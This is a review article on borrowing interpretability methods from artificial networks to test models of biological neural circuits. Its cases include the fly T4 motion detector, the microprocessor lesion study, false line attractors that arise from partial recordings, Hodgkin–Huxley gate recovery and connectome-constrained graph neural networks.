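# Interpretability methods from artificial networks as tests of models of biological neural circuits

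## Circuit hypotheses, network models and the methods used to open them

A biological neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out some function in an animal, such as detecting motion or holding a plan until it is time to move. Neuroscientists can seldom observe a whole circuit at work, so for more than a decade many have built artificial neural networks as models of parts of a nervous system and compared activity in these network models with activity in the animal. The two often agree well, but a network with thousands of units is itself hard to understand. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka and colleagues (2019) asked whether the field was just replacing one complex system with another without understanding either.

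One response has been to borrow interpretability methods, which AI researchers use to work out how a trained network arrives at its output. Anything researchers find inside a network model with these methods is a hypothesis about the animal's circuit, which then has to be tested.

### A circuit hypothesis: the fly's T4 neuron

A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which neurons, connected in which way, perform which operation. One of the best developed concerns motion vision in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Each photoreceptor in the fly's eye registers changes in brightness at one spot and cannot detect the direction of motion, so a later cell must compare neighbouring spots. For bright edges that cell is T4, which has four subtypes, one each for upward, downward, front-to-back and back-to-front motion. A similar type, T5, does the same for dark edges. *A common evolutionary origin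 for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways* reports that blocking both types abolishes motion responses in the large neurons that receive their input.

Theorists had candidates for the operation early on. In the Hassenstein–Reichardt model, the detector filters the signals from two neighbouring points differently in time and multiplies them, so it responds only when they coincide, as they do for motion in its preferred direction. The Barlow–Levick model, first proposed for the rabbit retina, instead uses division, with one signal cancelling the response to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Electron microscopy later showed which cells might perform these operations. T4 cells receive synapses from different cell types at different places along their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. In *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*,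 Nern and colleagues (2025) credit that discovery with launching a decade of experiments.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested the following hypothesis about the multiplying part. In the dark, a cell type called Mi9 steadily releases glutamate onto the tips of the T4 dendrite, which opens chloride channels and holds the T4 cell's voltage down. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches Mi9's patch of the visual field first and switches Mi9 off. This inhibition lifts just as two other cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, begin to excite the middle of the dendrite, so the excitation has a larger effect. Delayed inhibition from Mi4 and C3, at the dendrite's base, arrives too late to prevent the response. When an edge moves the other way, the inhibition from Mi4 and C3 coincides with the excitation.

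Groschner and colleagues tested the account's predictions at several scales. Glutamate puffed onto the dendrite lowered the T4 cell's input resistance (how far its voltage moves for a given current) by about 25%. During motion in the preferred direction, the resistance peaked at about 147% of its starting value, shortly before the voltage peaked. The resistance stayed level or dipped for the other edges they tried. They then used RNA interference, which suppresses the product of a chosen gene, to deplete the chloride channel in T4. This made the cells' tuning blunter, with motion 60° away from the preferred direction drawing about 90% of the maximal response, compared with 73% in normal cells. Flies with the channel depleted in T4 and T5 turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges but normally in response to dark ones.

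Even this hypothesis is still changing. Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, silenced the related cell types C2 and C3, which send inhibition back to earlier stages of the visual system. T4 cells then responded strongly to whole-field flashes, which normally evoke almost no response, and became less direction-selective. C3 supplies only 2.2% of T4's synapses, and most of the effect probably reaches T4 through cells such as Mi1, so a hypothesis limited to T4's direct inputs would not account for it.

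### What experimenters can measure

Groschner and colleagues recorded the voltage of single cells with a patch electrode, a precise method that yields few cells. To record larger populations, researchers place electrodes near many neurons and detect their spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes how software filters the trace, cuts out each candidate spike and sorts the spikes by waveform shape, often with manual corrections, to infer which neuron produced each one.

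Calcium imaging can record large numbers of cells, target chosen types and follow the same cells over time. The animal's neurons carry an engineered protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, which happens when a neuron is active. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* explains that the signal is a delayed, smoothed and nonlinear transformation of the spikes. A network fitted to this signal will reproduce some of the indicator's slow response along with the neurons' own behaviour.

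A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers slice the tissue very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, trace each cell through the stack with software and correct the tracing by hand. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the largest connectome so far by number of neurons, that of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The map is static and does not record what the cells do.

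Experimenters test whether a cell type matters by switching it off. Optogenetics makes genetically chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that a flash excites or inhibits them with millisecond precision. Older lesions and drugs were less precise in their timing and in which cells they affected. Henning and colleagues used only genetic tools, including a potassium channel that keeps the cells quiet and a protein that lets the experimenter block their synapses at a chosen moment.

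### Three kinds of network model

Many network models are recurrent, meaning that their units feed back on one another. *Embodied sensorimotor control* gives the usual form, here without its noise term:

$$\tau \dot{x} = -x + W_h h + W_s s + b_h, \qquad h = \sigma(x), \qquad a = W_o h + b_o$$

The vector $x$ holds the internal state of each unit, $h$ is the units' output after a nonlinearity $\sigma$, $s$ is the stimulus and $a$ is the behaviour. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast units react, and the matrices $W$ hold the connection strengths. How the modeller arrives at $W$ matters for interpretation.

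In a task-trained network, an optimiser adjusts the weights until the network solves a task that the animal also performs. The neural recordings are used only after training. Bayones and colleagues give the example of a network that Wang and colleagues trained to produce time intervals. Its recurrent connections determined the path its activity followed, and its input determined how fast the activity moved along that path. Training does not match units to particular neurons, so many correspondences between them are possible. Modellers reduce the number of possibilities by adding biological constraints, such as making each unit purely excitatory or purely inhibitory.

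A data-fitted network is trained to reproduce recorded neural activity. If it also predicts responses to new stimuli, neuroscientists call it a digital twin. The recorded neurons have counterparts in the model, but the recordings don't determine the connections that generate their activity or the influence of unrecorded cells, so different wirings can fit the same data. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* therefore argues for measures of when a fitted model offers a plausible mechanism, with the effects of perturbation as the test.

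Connectome-constrained networks take the pattern of connections from a wiring map. The most developed example in vision is flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system that Dhawan (2026) examined in *FlyHack*. It represents 64 cell types with about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but has only 734 free parameters outside its output decoder: 65 time constants and 65 resting potentials (one of the 64 cell types counts as two), and 604 strength factors, one for each connected pair of types. Training on a motion-estimation task set these values, so flyvis is also task-trained. Because its units stand for identified cell types, an explanation of the network can refer to cells that an experimenter can silence. However, Dhawan cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar in which connectivity alone often did not fully determine the dynamics of such networks.

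### The methods

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) groups several of these methods with optogenetics and single-neuron recording as tools for the same level of inquiry. The practical difference is that researchers can read and change every number in an artificial network.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some variable from a network's activity. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, describes how Li and colleagues trained a language model on move lists from the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activity, while linear ones did poorly. Successful decoding shows only that the information is present. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note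 that in human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise. Li and colleagues also altered the Othello model's activity until the probe's reading changed, and the model's moves changed too.

Ablation means removing a component and observing how the output changes. The result can depend on what replaces the missing signal. Dhawan distinguishes four options, which are nothing, the signal's average over the same stimulus, its average over other stimuli, and the signal from a different condition. The same-stimulus average was found to leak information about the stimulus back into the network. The rest of the network may also compensate for the missing component. Hu and colleagues cite language models in which later components partly do so, by an amount that varies with the input.

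In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies one component's activity from one run (the donor) into the other. If the output shifts towards that of the donor run, the component carries information that matters for the difference between the inputs. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann, whose work Lindsay reviews, used a related method on a recurrent image classifier. They replaced the recurrent signal evoked by an object in one place with the signal from an image where the object was elsewhere. Accuracy fell further than under a control perturbation, which is evidence that the network uses location to recognise objects.

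Attribution replaces those separate runs with a calculation. The gradient $\partial y/\partial a$ is the rate at which the output $y$ changes with a component's activity $a$, so swapping $a$ for $a'$ changes the output by roughly $(a'-a)\,\partial y/\partial a$. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component. The estimate is inaccurate when the output does not change linearly between $a$ and $a'$, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path between them. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find neurons tied to particular facts in a language model, and could control whether the model expressed a fact by changing as few as four of them.

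Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that addresses this by rewriting an activity vector $x$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilding $x$ from the list. Training commonly minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and a larger $\lambda$ makes fewer features active. The features are often easier to interpret than units, but they are not the only possible decomposition. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different features that span the same space.

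Automated circuit search looks for a sufficient circuit, a subset of components that still produces the behaviour, within a stated tolerance, when the other components are removed. The simplest version removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. Testing every connection takes a lot of computation, so many versions first rank connections by attribution. The result depends on the choices made for ablation, and a network may contain more than one sufficient circuit.

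### From recordings to a claim about the animal

Researchers build a network model from data from an animal or from a task the animal performs. They use interpretability methods to explain the network and derive a prediction from that explanation, which experimenters then test in the animal.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) analyzed flyvis and traced T4's preference for one direction mainly to the timing of inhibition from Mi4. If that is right, removing Mi4's inhibition in a fly should weaken the preference. This explanation only partly matches that of Groschner and colleagues, whose depletion experiment showed that the Mi9 side of the dendrite sharpens the tuning, most visibly at directions where Mi4 and C3 have little effect.

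The inference from a network model to a biological circuit can fail at any one step while the others hold. A network may fit the data using a computation the animal does not use, so Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model first as a source of hypotheses about the world outside it. They want the resulting predictions tested independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. An explanation can also be too vague to predict anything. "Component A matters" is compatible with many accounts of what A does, so Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation and derive from it which quantities should change under a perturbation and which should not. Experiments on the animal can also be hard to interpret. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region.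 The results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits.

People often conflate three comparisons. The first is between an explanation and the network it describes, and tests whether the simplified account predicts what the network does, including under intervention. It involves no animal. The second is between the network and the animal. It requires no explanation, so a model can score highly on recordings while nobody knows how it works. The third is between the network and an older circuit model built by hand. For example, Groschner and colleagues' electrical simulation of a single T4 cell, with two free parameters for each of five input types, captured the cell's voltage for bright and dark edges moving in both directions. A far larger network that did equally well on those four stimuli would be an improvement only if it also predicted something the small model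 cannot, or revealed a mechanism nobody had thought to build in.

Researchers can work through the chain in different orders. The 2025 preprint *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes two routes. On the Mechanism-to-Brain route, researchers extract a mechanism from a network and use it to form hypotheses about how neurons might implement it. On the Brain-to-Mechanism route, they start from an observed correspondence, such as a layer whose activity matches that of a brain area, and use interpretability methods to find the model components that could carry out the shared computation. Findings on either route narrow the search on the other, and a mismatch between model and data is a reason to revise both the analysis of the network and the hypothesis about the brain. The first route can produce a mechanism that has no counterpart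 in the brain, while errors in the measure of matching carry over into the second.

### Lindsay's case: explaining a change in behaviour

Lindsay argues for starting with how a change in neural circuits or activity produces a given change in behaviour, a narrower question than "how does this circuit work?". If the same animal responds differently to the same input before and after learning, or with and without attention, whatever differs in the neurons is a candidate cause. With this approach, researchers also don't have to define a capacity such as "attention" before looking for its neurons. That process tends to be circular because they use the neurons to decide which behaviours draw on the capacity.

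Artificial networks suit the question because they produce behaviour and an experimenter can alter any part of them. Lindsay sees two uses for them. The first is to test an existing hypothesis by building the suspected neural change into a network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the animal's does. Fox, Birman and Gardner did this for spatial attention, which both amplifies neurons' responses and shifts the regions of the visual field they respond to. In their network, amplification alone was necessary and sufficient for the improvement in performance. The second use is to generate hypotheses by training a network until it shows the behavioural change, finding the cause inside it, and then looking for the same cause in the brain. Makino found units in a trained agent that encoded the expected value of actions. Ablating them slowed the agent's learning of a task composed of skills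 it already had, while ablating other units did not.

Hand-built models can fill both roles, but Lindsay argues for trained networks because they cope with realistic stimuli and may develop mechanisms nobody put there. Their tie to biology is looser. Lindsay requires only the trend in performance and a description of its cause, not an exact quantitative match with neural activity, and places the contribution at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Marr's levels with a cash register. The computational level is that it adds, the algorithm is carrying digits in decimal, and the implementation is gears or silicon. A network without identified cells can help explain a circuit's algorithm but hardly its implementation.

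Matching trends is a weak test, however. Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani compared several forms of recurrence in networks that recognise objects, and all of them captured the trends in human performance over time, but through different internal dynamics. Distinguishing them required brain-imaging data, which favoured feedback that carries predictions. Lindsay therefore counts finding a mechanism in a network as only indirect support for its role in the brain, and considers better ways of manipulating real circuits indispensable.

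## Tests on systems whose mechanism is already known

Neuroscientists usually cannot check their explanation of an animal's circuit against a known correct one. In a known-answer test, researchers take a system whose mechanism they already know, such as a computer chip or a simulated circuit, give a method only the kind of data an experimenter could collect, and check whether the method's conclusion is correct. Researchers use the same design to check measures of similarity between networks and brains, and to check circuit searches in flyvis, where exhaustive ablation provides the correct answer. This section covers tests of the standard tools for analysing recordings, and of the practice of fitting a network to recordings and inferring a mechanism from the fitted network.

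### A microprocessor treated as a model organism

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, producing an exact map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulator that tracks the state of each one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", although they simulated only the start-up of each game.

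Computer science students learn that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or has an arithmetic unit combine them. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's usual methods, applied to a processor, lead to anything like this correct description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports lesion experiments in which each transistor in a simulated chip was disabled in turn to see whether each of three games still started. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The loss of any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, so a researcher could call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". But these transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, and the pattern would be unlikely to extend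 to a fourth game. The lesion measurements were accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a part is for a game because the game fails without it. Researchers who ablate units in a network model can make the same mistake.

Tuning curves, which plot a cell's response against some property of the stimulus, were misleading in another way. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show plays a direct part in setting that brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

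They also applied Granger causality, a method that infers that X influences Y when X's past improves predictions of Y. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Without the circuit diagram, the output would give no way to tell the real influences from the false one.

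Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six time-varying signals. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important variables, but knowing that the population carries them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from chips to brains. A processor is deterministic and designed by people, and each transistor has three terminals, whereas a neuron may have thousands of inputs. They argue that several of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. Some of the failure is also due to the experiment rather than the methods. Starting a game exercises many functions at once, and they concede that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also applied the methods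 in fairly standard textbook form. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods don't automatically produce an explanation, however much data there is, than that they can't contribute to one.

### Artificial networks as a proving ground

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed artificial networks as a test system closer to the brain, because their units behave roughly as many neuroscientists already think neurons behave. A trained network only has to satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested. It doesn't have to work as the brain does, just as one method can apply to two species that solve a task differently. Artificial networks don't satisfy the assumptions of some methods. For instance, most lack oscillations and trial-to-trial noise unless someone adds them, and then the result depends on how they were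 added.

The proposal is unusual in that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm in advance. Lindsay regards this as an advantage, because a researcher who already has the answer may unknowingly steer the analysis towards it, and hand-built test data tend to contain only the simple mechanisms people expect. Researchers check the analysis afterwards through experiments on the network. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels: it is null or uninterpretable, it offers some intuition, it is definite enough to suggest an experiment, or the experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

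Lindsay's worked example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite added image noise. The researcher uses demixed principal component analysis to try to split the network's activity into components that each follow one variable, here the digit or the type of noise. If the split succeeds, the researcher rebuilds the activity without the noise components and runs the rest of the network on it. If classification then improves, as it should, the method reaches the top grade for that network. Researchers would then repeat the exercise with many networks and tools and publish every planned result, including null results.

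This is a plan with no results yet, and its standard of success is weaker than checking an explanation against a known mechanism. A confirmed prediction would show that the noise components interfere with classification, but not how the network separates digit from noise, since several mechanisms could produce the same result. Simulated circuits with a built-in mechanism can reveal when an explanation names the wrong one, but they introduce the bias Lindsay describes.

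### A line attractor that is not there

Single neurons often forget their input within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, yet animals add up evidence over seconds. So some circuit must integrate, which means keeping a running total of its input. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that integrate by different known mechanisms and tested whether fitting a model to recordings could distinguish them (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, 2024).

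Both circuits obey the same equation,

$$\tau \dot{z} = -z + Jz + bu,$$

where $z$ is the activity of the $D$ neurons, $u$ is the input, $b$ sets how the input enters, $J$ holds the connection strengths, and $\tau$ is the time constant with which a neuron on its own loses its activity. To find how long the circuit remembers, consider a pattern of activity that the connections return unchanged except for a scaling factor $\lambda$. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of $J$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For that pattern the leak $-z$ and the feedback $\lambda z$ combine into $-(1-\lambda)z$, so the pattern decays exponentially with time constant

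$$\tau_i = \frac{\tau}{|1-\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda_i|}.$$

$\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part, which matters only when eigenvalues are complex. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0 decays with the single neuron's time constant, and one with an eigenvalue near 1 lasts far longer.

A line attractor has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the others well below it. Along the corresponding eigenvector, feedback exactly replaces what leaks away, so activity stays where the input has pushed it, and its position along this line is the running total of the input. In the classic version, each of the $D$ neurons excites every other with strength $1/(D-1)$. The eigenvalue must be tuned precisely, because if it is $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the total fades with time constant $\tau/\varepsilon$.

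In a feedforward chain of $D$ stages, each stage smooths its input over a time $\tau$ and passes the result to the next, so a trace of the original input survives for about $\tau D$. No stage excites itself, and every eigenvalue of the connectivity matrix $J$ is 0. The chain is called functionally feedforward when its stages are patterns of activity spread over the whole population rather than separate neurons. The wiring then looks recurrent, even though activity moves through the stages in one direction. Qian and colleagues added connections from each stage to the last stage to keep the overall activity simple, as it is in a line attractor.

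They measured the difference between the mechanisms with the line attractor score, which Nair and colleagues had introduced in work on the hypothalamus:

$$\text{score} = \log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2),$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Nair and colleagues took a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. For example, suppose $\tau$ is 100 ms and the two largest eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5. The time constants are $100/0.01$ ms, or 10 s, and $100/0.5$ ms, or 0.2 s. Their ratio is 50 and the score is 5.6. For a pure chain, all the time constants are 100 ms and the score is 0.

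Qian and colleagues gave each circuit 500 neurons. The line attractor's leading eigenvalue was 0.999 and the rest were 0.2, so its true score by the formula was about 9.6. They drove both circuits, the "teachers", with a known input and recorded 25 neurons (5%) from each. They then fitted a latent linear dynamical system to each recording, giving the fitting procedure the true input too. This model treats the recorded activity as a projection of a small hidden recurrent network, here with five dimensions. After fitting, they computed the hidden network's eigenvalues.

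Both fits followed the recorded activity closely and scored above 6. A score that high is correct for the line attractor, although the fit underestimated the longest time constant. It is wrong for the chain, whose fitted model contained one very slow direction that does not exist in the circuit that produced the data.

The error follows from the model's size. A chain of 500 stages can hold a memory for about $500\tau$, while a chain built from five latent dimensions could hold one for only about $5\tau$. The recorded activity changes more slowly than that, and the single-unit time constant is fixed, so a five-dimensional model can reproduce the activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1. The fitting procedure selects the best available model, and every good model of that size has a line attractor.

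Qian and colleagues then found a case they could solve on paper. Noise drives the teacher, the experimenter records $d$ of its $D$ neurons for a very long time, and a "student" network with one unit per recorded neuron estimates the connections. With $B$ for the true connections, $S$ for the covariance of all the neurons' activity, $P$ for the selection of recorded neurons and $\rho$ for a small penalty on large weights, the estimate is

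$$\hat{A} = PBSP^\top (PSP^\top + \rho I)^{-1}.$$

If $P$ selects every neuron and $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $S$ cancels and the estimate equals $B$. Otherwise the estimate is in effect a regression, which attributes to the recorded neurons whatever part of the unrecorded neurons' influence correlates with them.

Consider a chain in which neuron $i$ receives input only from neuron $i+1$. If we record only the first $d$ neurons, then as the chain grows longer, the estimate approaches the true connections among them, plus a false connection through which neuron $d$ excites itself with strength 1. Neuron $d$'s real input comes from the unrecorded neuron $d+1$, whose slow activity comes to resemble neuron $d$'s own, so the regression cannot separate the two. This self-connection alone gives the estimated network an eigenvalue of 1, and so a line attractor.

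The same analysis shows that partial recording never makes the fitted time constants longer than the longest true one if the teacher's connections are "normal" in the mathematical sense, which includes all symmetric wiring. In such a circuit, patterns of activity decay independently of one another. The fitted model still recovers a genuine symmetric line attractor under heavy subsampling, as long as the attractor is close to perfect. Fitted time constants can be too long with non-normal connections, in which one pattern feeds another.

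The same problem occurs in networks with low-rank connectivity, where the weight matrix is a combination of a few patterns. Many models of cortex use such connectivity. Qian and colleagues built low-rank teachers whose eigenvalues were all 0 and recorded 5% of their neurons. The student acquired a false line attractor from a rank-two teacher and a false plane attractor from a rank-three teacher. In nonlinear networks, they found spurious stable states and limit cycles, which are self-sustaining oscillations. Three other common fitting methods also gave the wrong attractor structure, and in one test, adding 200 hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not fix the problem.

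Researchers usually make this problem worse by choosing the smallest latent space that explains enough of the variance. For these integrators, that rule would give at most two dimensions. Inspecting the fitted model more carefully, for instance with fixed-point analysis, which looks for states where activity stops changing, would not help because the model does contain the false attractor.

A fitted model is expected to score high under both mechanisms, so a high score is poor evidence for one over the other. This does not show that published line attractors are mistaken. Qian and colleagues point to direct perturbation of the neurons as the way to decide. The equations suggest that a push along a true line attractor should persist. In a chain, activity pushed into the last stage should fade within about $\tau$, while activity pushed into an early stage should travel along the chain. It is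 still unknown how precisely an experimenter would have to target the neurons to see the difference. The tests were also easier than real experiments in other ways, since a real circuit receives inputs that nobody has measured.

### Recovering a neuron's hidden state but not its dynamics

Qian and colleagues compared whole circuits. The next test concerns a single cell, and the best-known equations in neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse of the squid's giant axon with three hidden variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, that set how far the membrane's channels are open. The potassium conductance is proportional to $n^4$ and the sodium conductance to $m^3h$. Each of these gates moves towards a target that depends on the voltage,

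$$\dot{x} = \frac{x_\infty(V)-x}{\tau_x(V)}, \qquad x \in \{n,m,h\},$$

and $m$ is the fastest.

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked whether a trained model would find the same mechanism. They simulated 2,600 recordings from two kinds of experiment: current clamp, where the experimenter injects a current and measures the voltage, and voltage clamp, where the experimenter imposes a voltage and measures the current. The models received only current and voltage. They did not use the gates to train models or choose between them, and examined the gates only once each model was final. This addresses much of Lindsay's worry about researchers who know the answer.

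The main model is built so that its hidden variables stay between 0 and 1 and relax at voltage-dependent rates, and its current is a sum of conductance-like terms. The number of gates and the way they combine are not built in.

They then ran four tests. The first checked whether the model could predict the response over the next 20 ms. The second checked whether a simple map, fitted after training, could reproduce the gates from the model's hidden state and the voltage. The third checked whether that map still worked for kinds of stimulation absent from training. The fourth used the map to translate the model's own dynamics into gate coordinates and checked whether the gates moved as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations require.

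Prediction error fell from 0.632 with one hidden variable to 0.455 with three, the true number of gates, and the differences between training runs almost vanished at three. On familiar kinds of stimulation, the map recovered the gates with an $R^2$ of 0.995, where 1 is perfect. On new kinds, $R^2$ was only 0.378 with three hidden variables and exceeded 0.8 only with five or six.

The fourth test went badly. Zang and colleagues evaluated the state and its rate of change at the same 39,616 points under voltage clamp:

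| Hidden variables | $R^2$ for $m$ from voltage alone | $R^2$ for $m$ from voltage and hidden state | $R^2$ for the rate of change of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

In the second column, the imposed voltage predicts $m$ nearly as well with no model, so the third column is weaker evidence than it appears that the model rediscovered the $m$ gate. The map from hidden state to gates is also a kind of probe and has the usual weakness of probes.

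A small error in a fast gate also produces a large error in its rate of change. If the decoded gate is off by $e$, the Hodgkin–Huxley equation gives a rate of change that is off by $-e/\tau_x$. An error of 0.01 produces a rate error of magnitude 0.05 per millisecond in a gate with a time constant of 0.2 ms, but only 0.002 per millisecond in a gate with a time constant of 5 ms. The map's translation of the model's dynamics introduces a second error that adds to the first or partly cancels it, so two models with nearly identical state scores can have very different dynamics.

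Zang and colleagues checked whether the fourth test was too strict for anything to pass by applying it to the true Hodgkin–Huxley variables after a linear and after a nonlinear change of coordinates. The transformed variables scored 0.995 and 0.970, respectively. Larger and more flexible maps did not close the gap for the trained models, and models with other architectures also had a gap. The sequence model that predicted best had an $R^2$ of 0.993 for decoding $m$ but only 0.406 for the rate of change of $m$.

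The kind of experiment matters, as a comparison of two versions of an equation-discovery method shows. Only one version received the experimenter's command as an input. Both recovered the gates about equally well on new kinds of stimulation (0.735 and 0.740). Under voltage clamp, however, the version with the command predicted the rate of change of its own hidden variables with an $R^2$ of 0.628, while the version without it scored −0.124, which is worse than predicting the average.

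The study covers one simulated neuron with fixed parameters and limits its conclusion to the models and maps tested. But the conditions were favourable, with clean data and a model similar in form to the true system, so there is little reason to expect good state recovery to be a more reliable guide in a real cell.

### Adding the wiring diagram

More information about the circuit might be enough if prediction and decoding are not. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) measured how much each kind of information contributes. The test system is a simulated larval zebrafish that swims to keep its place when the scene around it drifts. The task was to recover a part of its circuit with 36 units, which carry motion signals from the eyes to the centres that set swimming speed and turning. A language model wrote and revised candidate models as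 computer code, and the search kept those that best predicted the units' activity. The search used three patterns of visual motion for training and held out a fourth.

Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit only the past activity of its units, without the sensory input, and it predicted worse than a baseline that assumes activity will stay at its recent average. The circuit's dynamics die away when nothing drives them, while the recorded activity continues because the stimulus does. A search that ranked models by prediction error without the sensory input would therefore have rejected the correct one.

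With the sensory input included, the search found models that beat established forecasting methods at every time range. However, their effective connections, meaning how much a small change in one unit alters another, did not match the circuit's, and their predictions failed on the held-back stimulus. When the search was also given which connections exist and which don't, it recovered the mechanism. The models' effective connections then had the right signs and close to the right strengths, and the models generalised to the held-back stimulus.

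This is the clearest evidence so far that a connectome adds information that activity data lack, at least in a small circuit. The test's conditions would be hard to match in real experiments, however. All 36 units were recorded without the distortions of calcium imaging, and the models received both the visual signal and the fish's swimming state as input.

### Recovery from complete recordings

Two studies of graph neural networks report the most complete recoveries of the known mechanisms. A graph neural network treats each neuron as a node and learns what the nodes send one another along their connections, so its parts can be read directly as wiring, cell properties and signalling rules.

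Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, simulated populations of 1,000 to 8,000 neurons and trained a graph neural network on the activity alone. The network learned the strength of every connection, a short code for each neuron, and two functions, one for how a neuron changes by itself and one for how it affects others. With 1,000 neurons of four types, the learned connections matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and grouping the neurons by their codes put every one in its correct type. A further step recovered the equations in symbolic form. With 8,000 neurons, the network recovered all 64 million connection strengths equally well. When Allier and colleagues ignored differences between cells by making all neurons share one code, the $R^2$ fell to 0.92.

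Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. Started from new initial values, the trained network tracked the simulation with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for up to 400 time steps and 0.36 at 800. Small errors accumulate even when a model's connections are almost exactly right, so a model can also recover the mechanism and still make poor long forecasts.

The network received the activity of every neuron directly, not through an indicator, typically for 100,000 time points, although about 20,000 were enough for 1,000 neurons. Most importantly, its equation had the same form as the simulator's, with a term for a neuron's own dynamics plus a weighted sum of signals from the others. Allier and colleagues list complications that real tissue would add, including connections that change over time, delays, chemical signals that diffuse, and indirect measurements of activity.

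In a second study, *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld used a more realistic target, the central part of flyvis, with 13,741 neurons of 65 types and 434,122 connections. This time they gave the network the visual input, the voltage of every neuron and a list of which neurons connect, but not the connection strengths. The network recovered the strengths with an $R^2$ of 0.99, the time constants with 1.00 and the resting potentials with 0.98, and its codes identified the cell type of 91% of the neurons.

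Those figures come from the simulation with the most internal noise. Noise helped more than any single training setting, probably because it pushes neurons into combinations of activity that the visual stimuli alone never produce, which makes the neurons' effects easier to tell apart. The recovery also held up when the wiring list included up to four false connections for every real one. A network trained on the intact circuit correctly predicted the activity of a new simulation with half of the connections removed. This tests the mechanism by intervention, which was not done for Qian's or Zang's fitted models.

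The way the training settings were chosen limits how far this success transfers. Allier and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is ill-posed, since many combinations of parameters predict the activity equally well. To choose among about 20 training settings, they used an AI coding agent that ran experiments and proposed new ones, judging the settings by how accurately and consistently the network recovered the true parameters. In a real fly, those parameters are unknown. The settings may carry over to real recordings, but the test does not show that someone without the true parameters would have found them.

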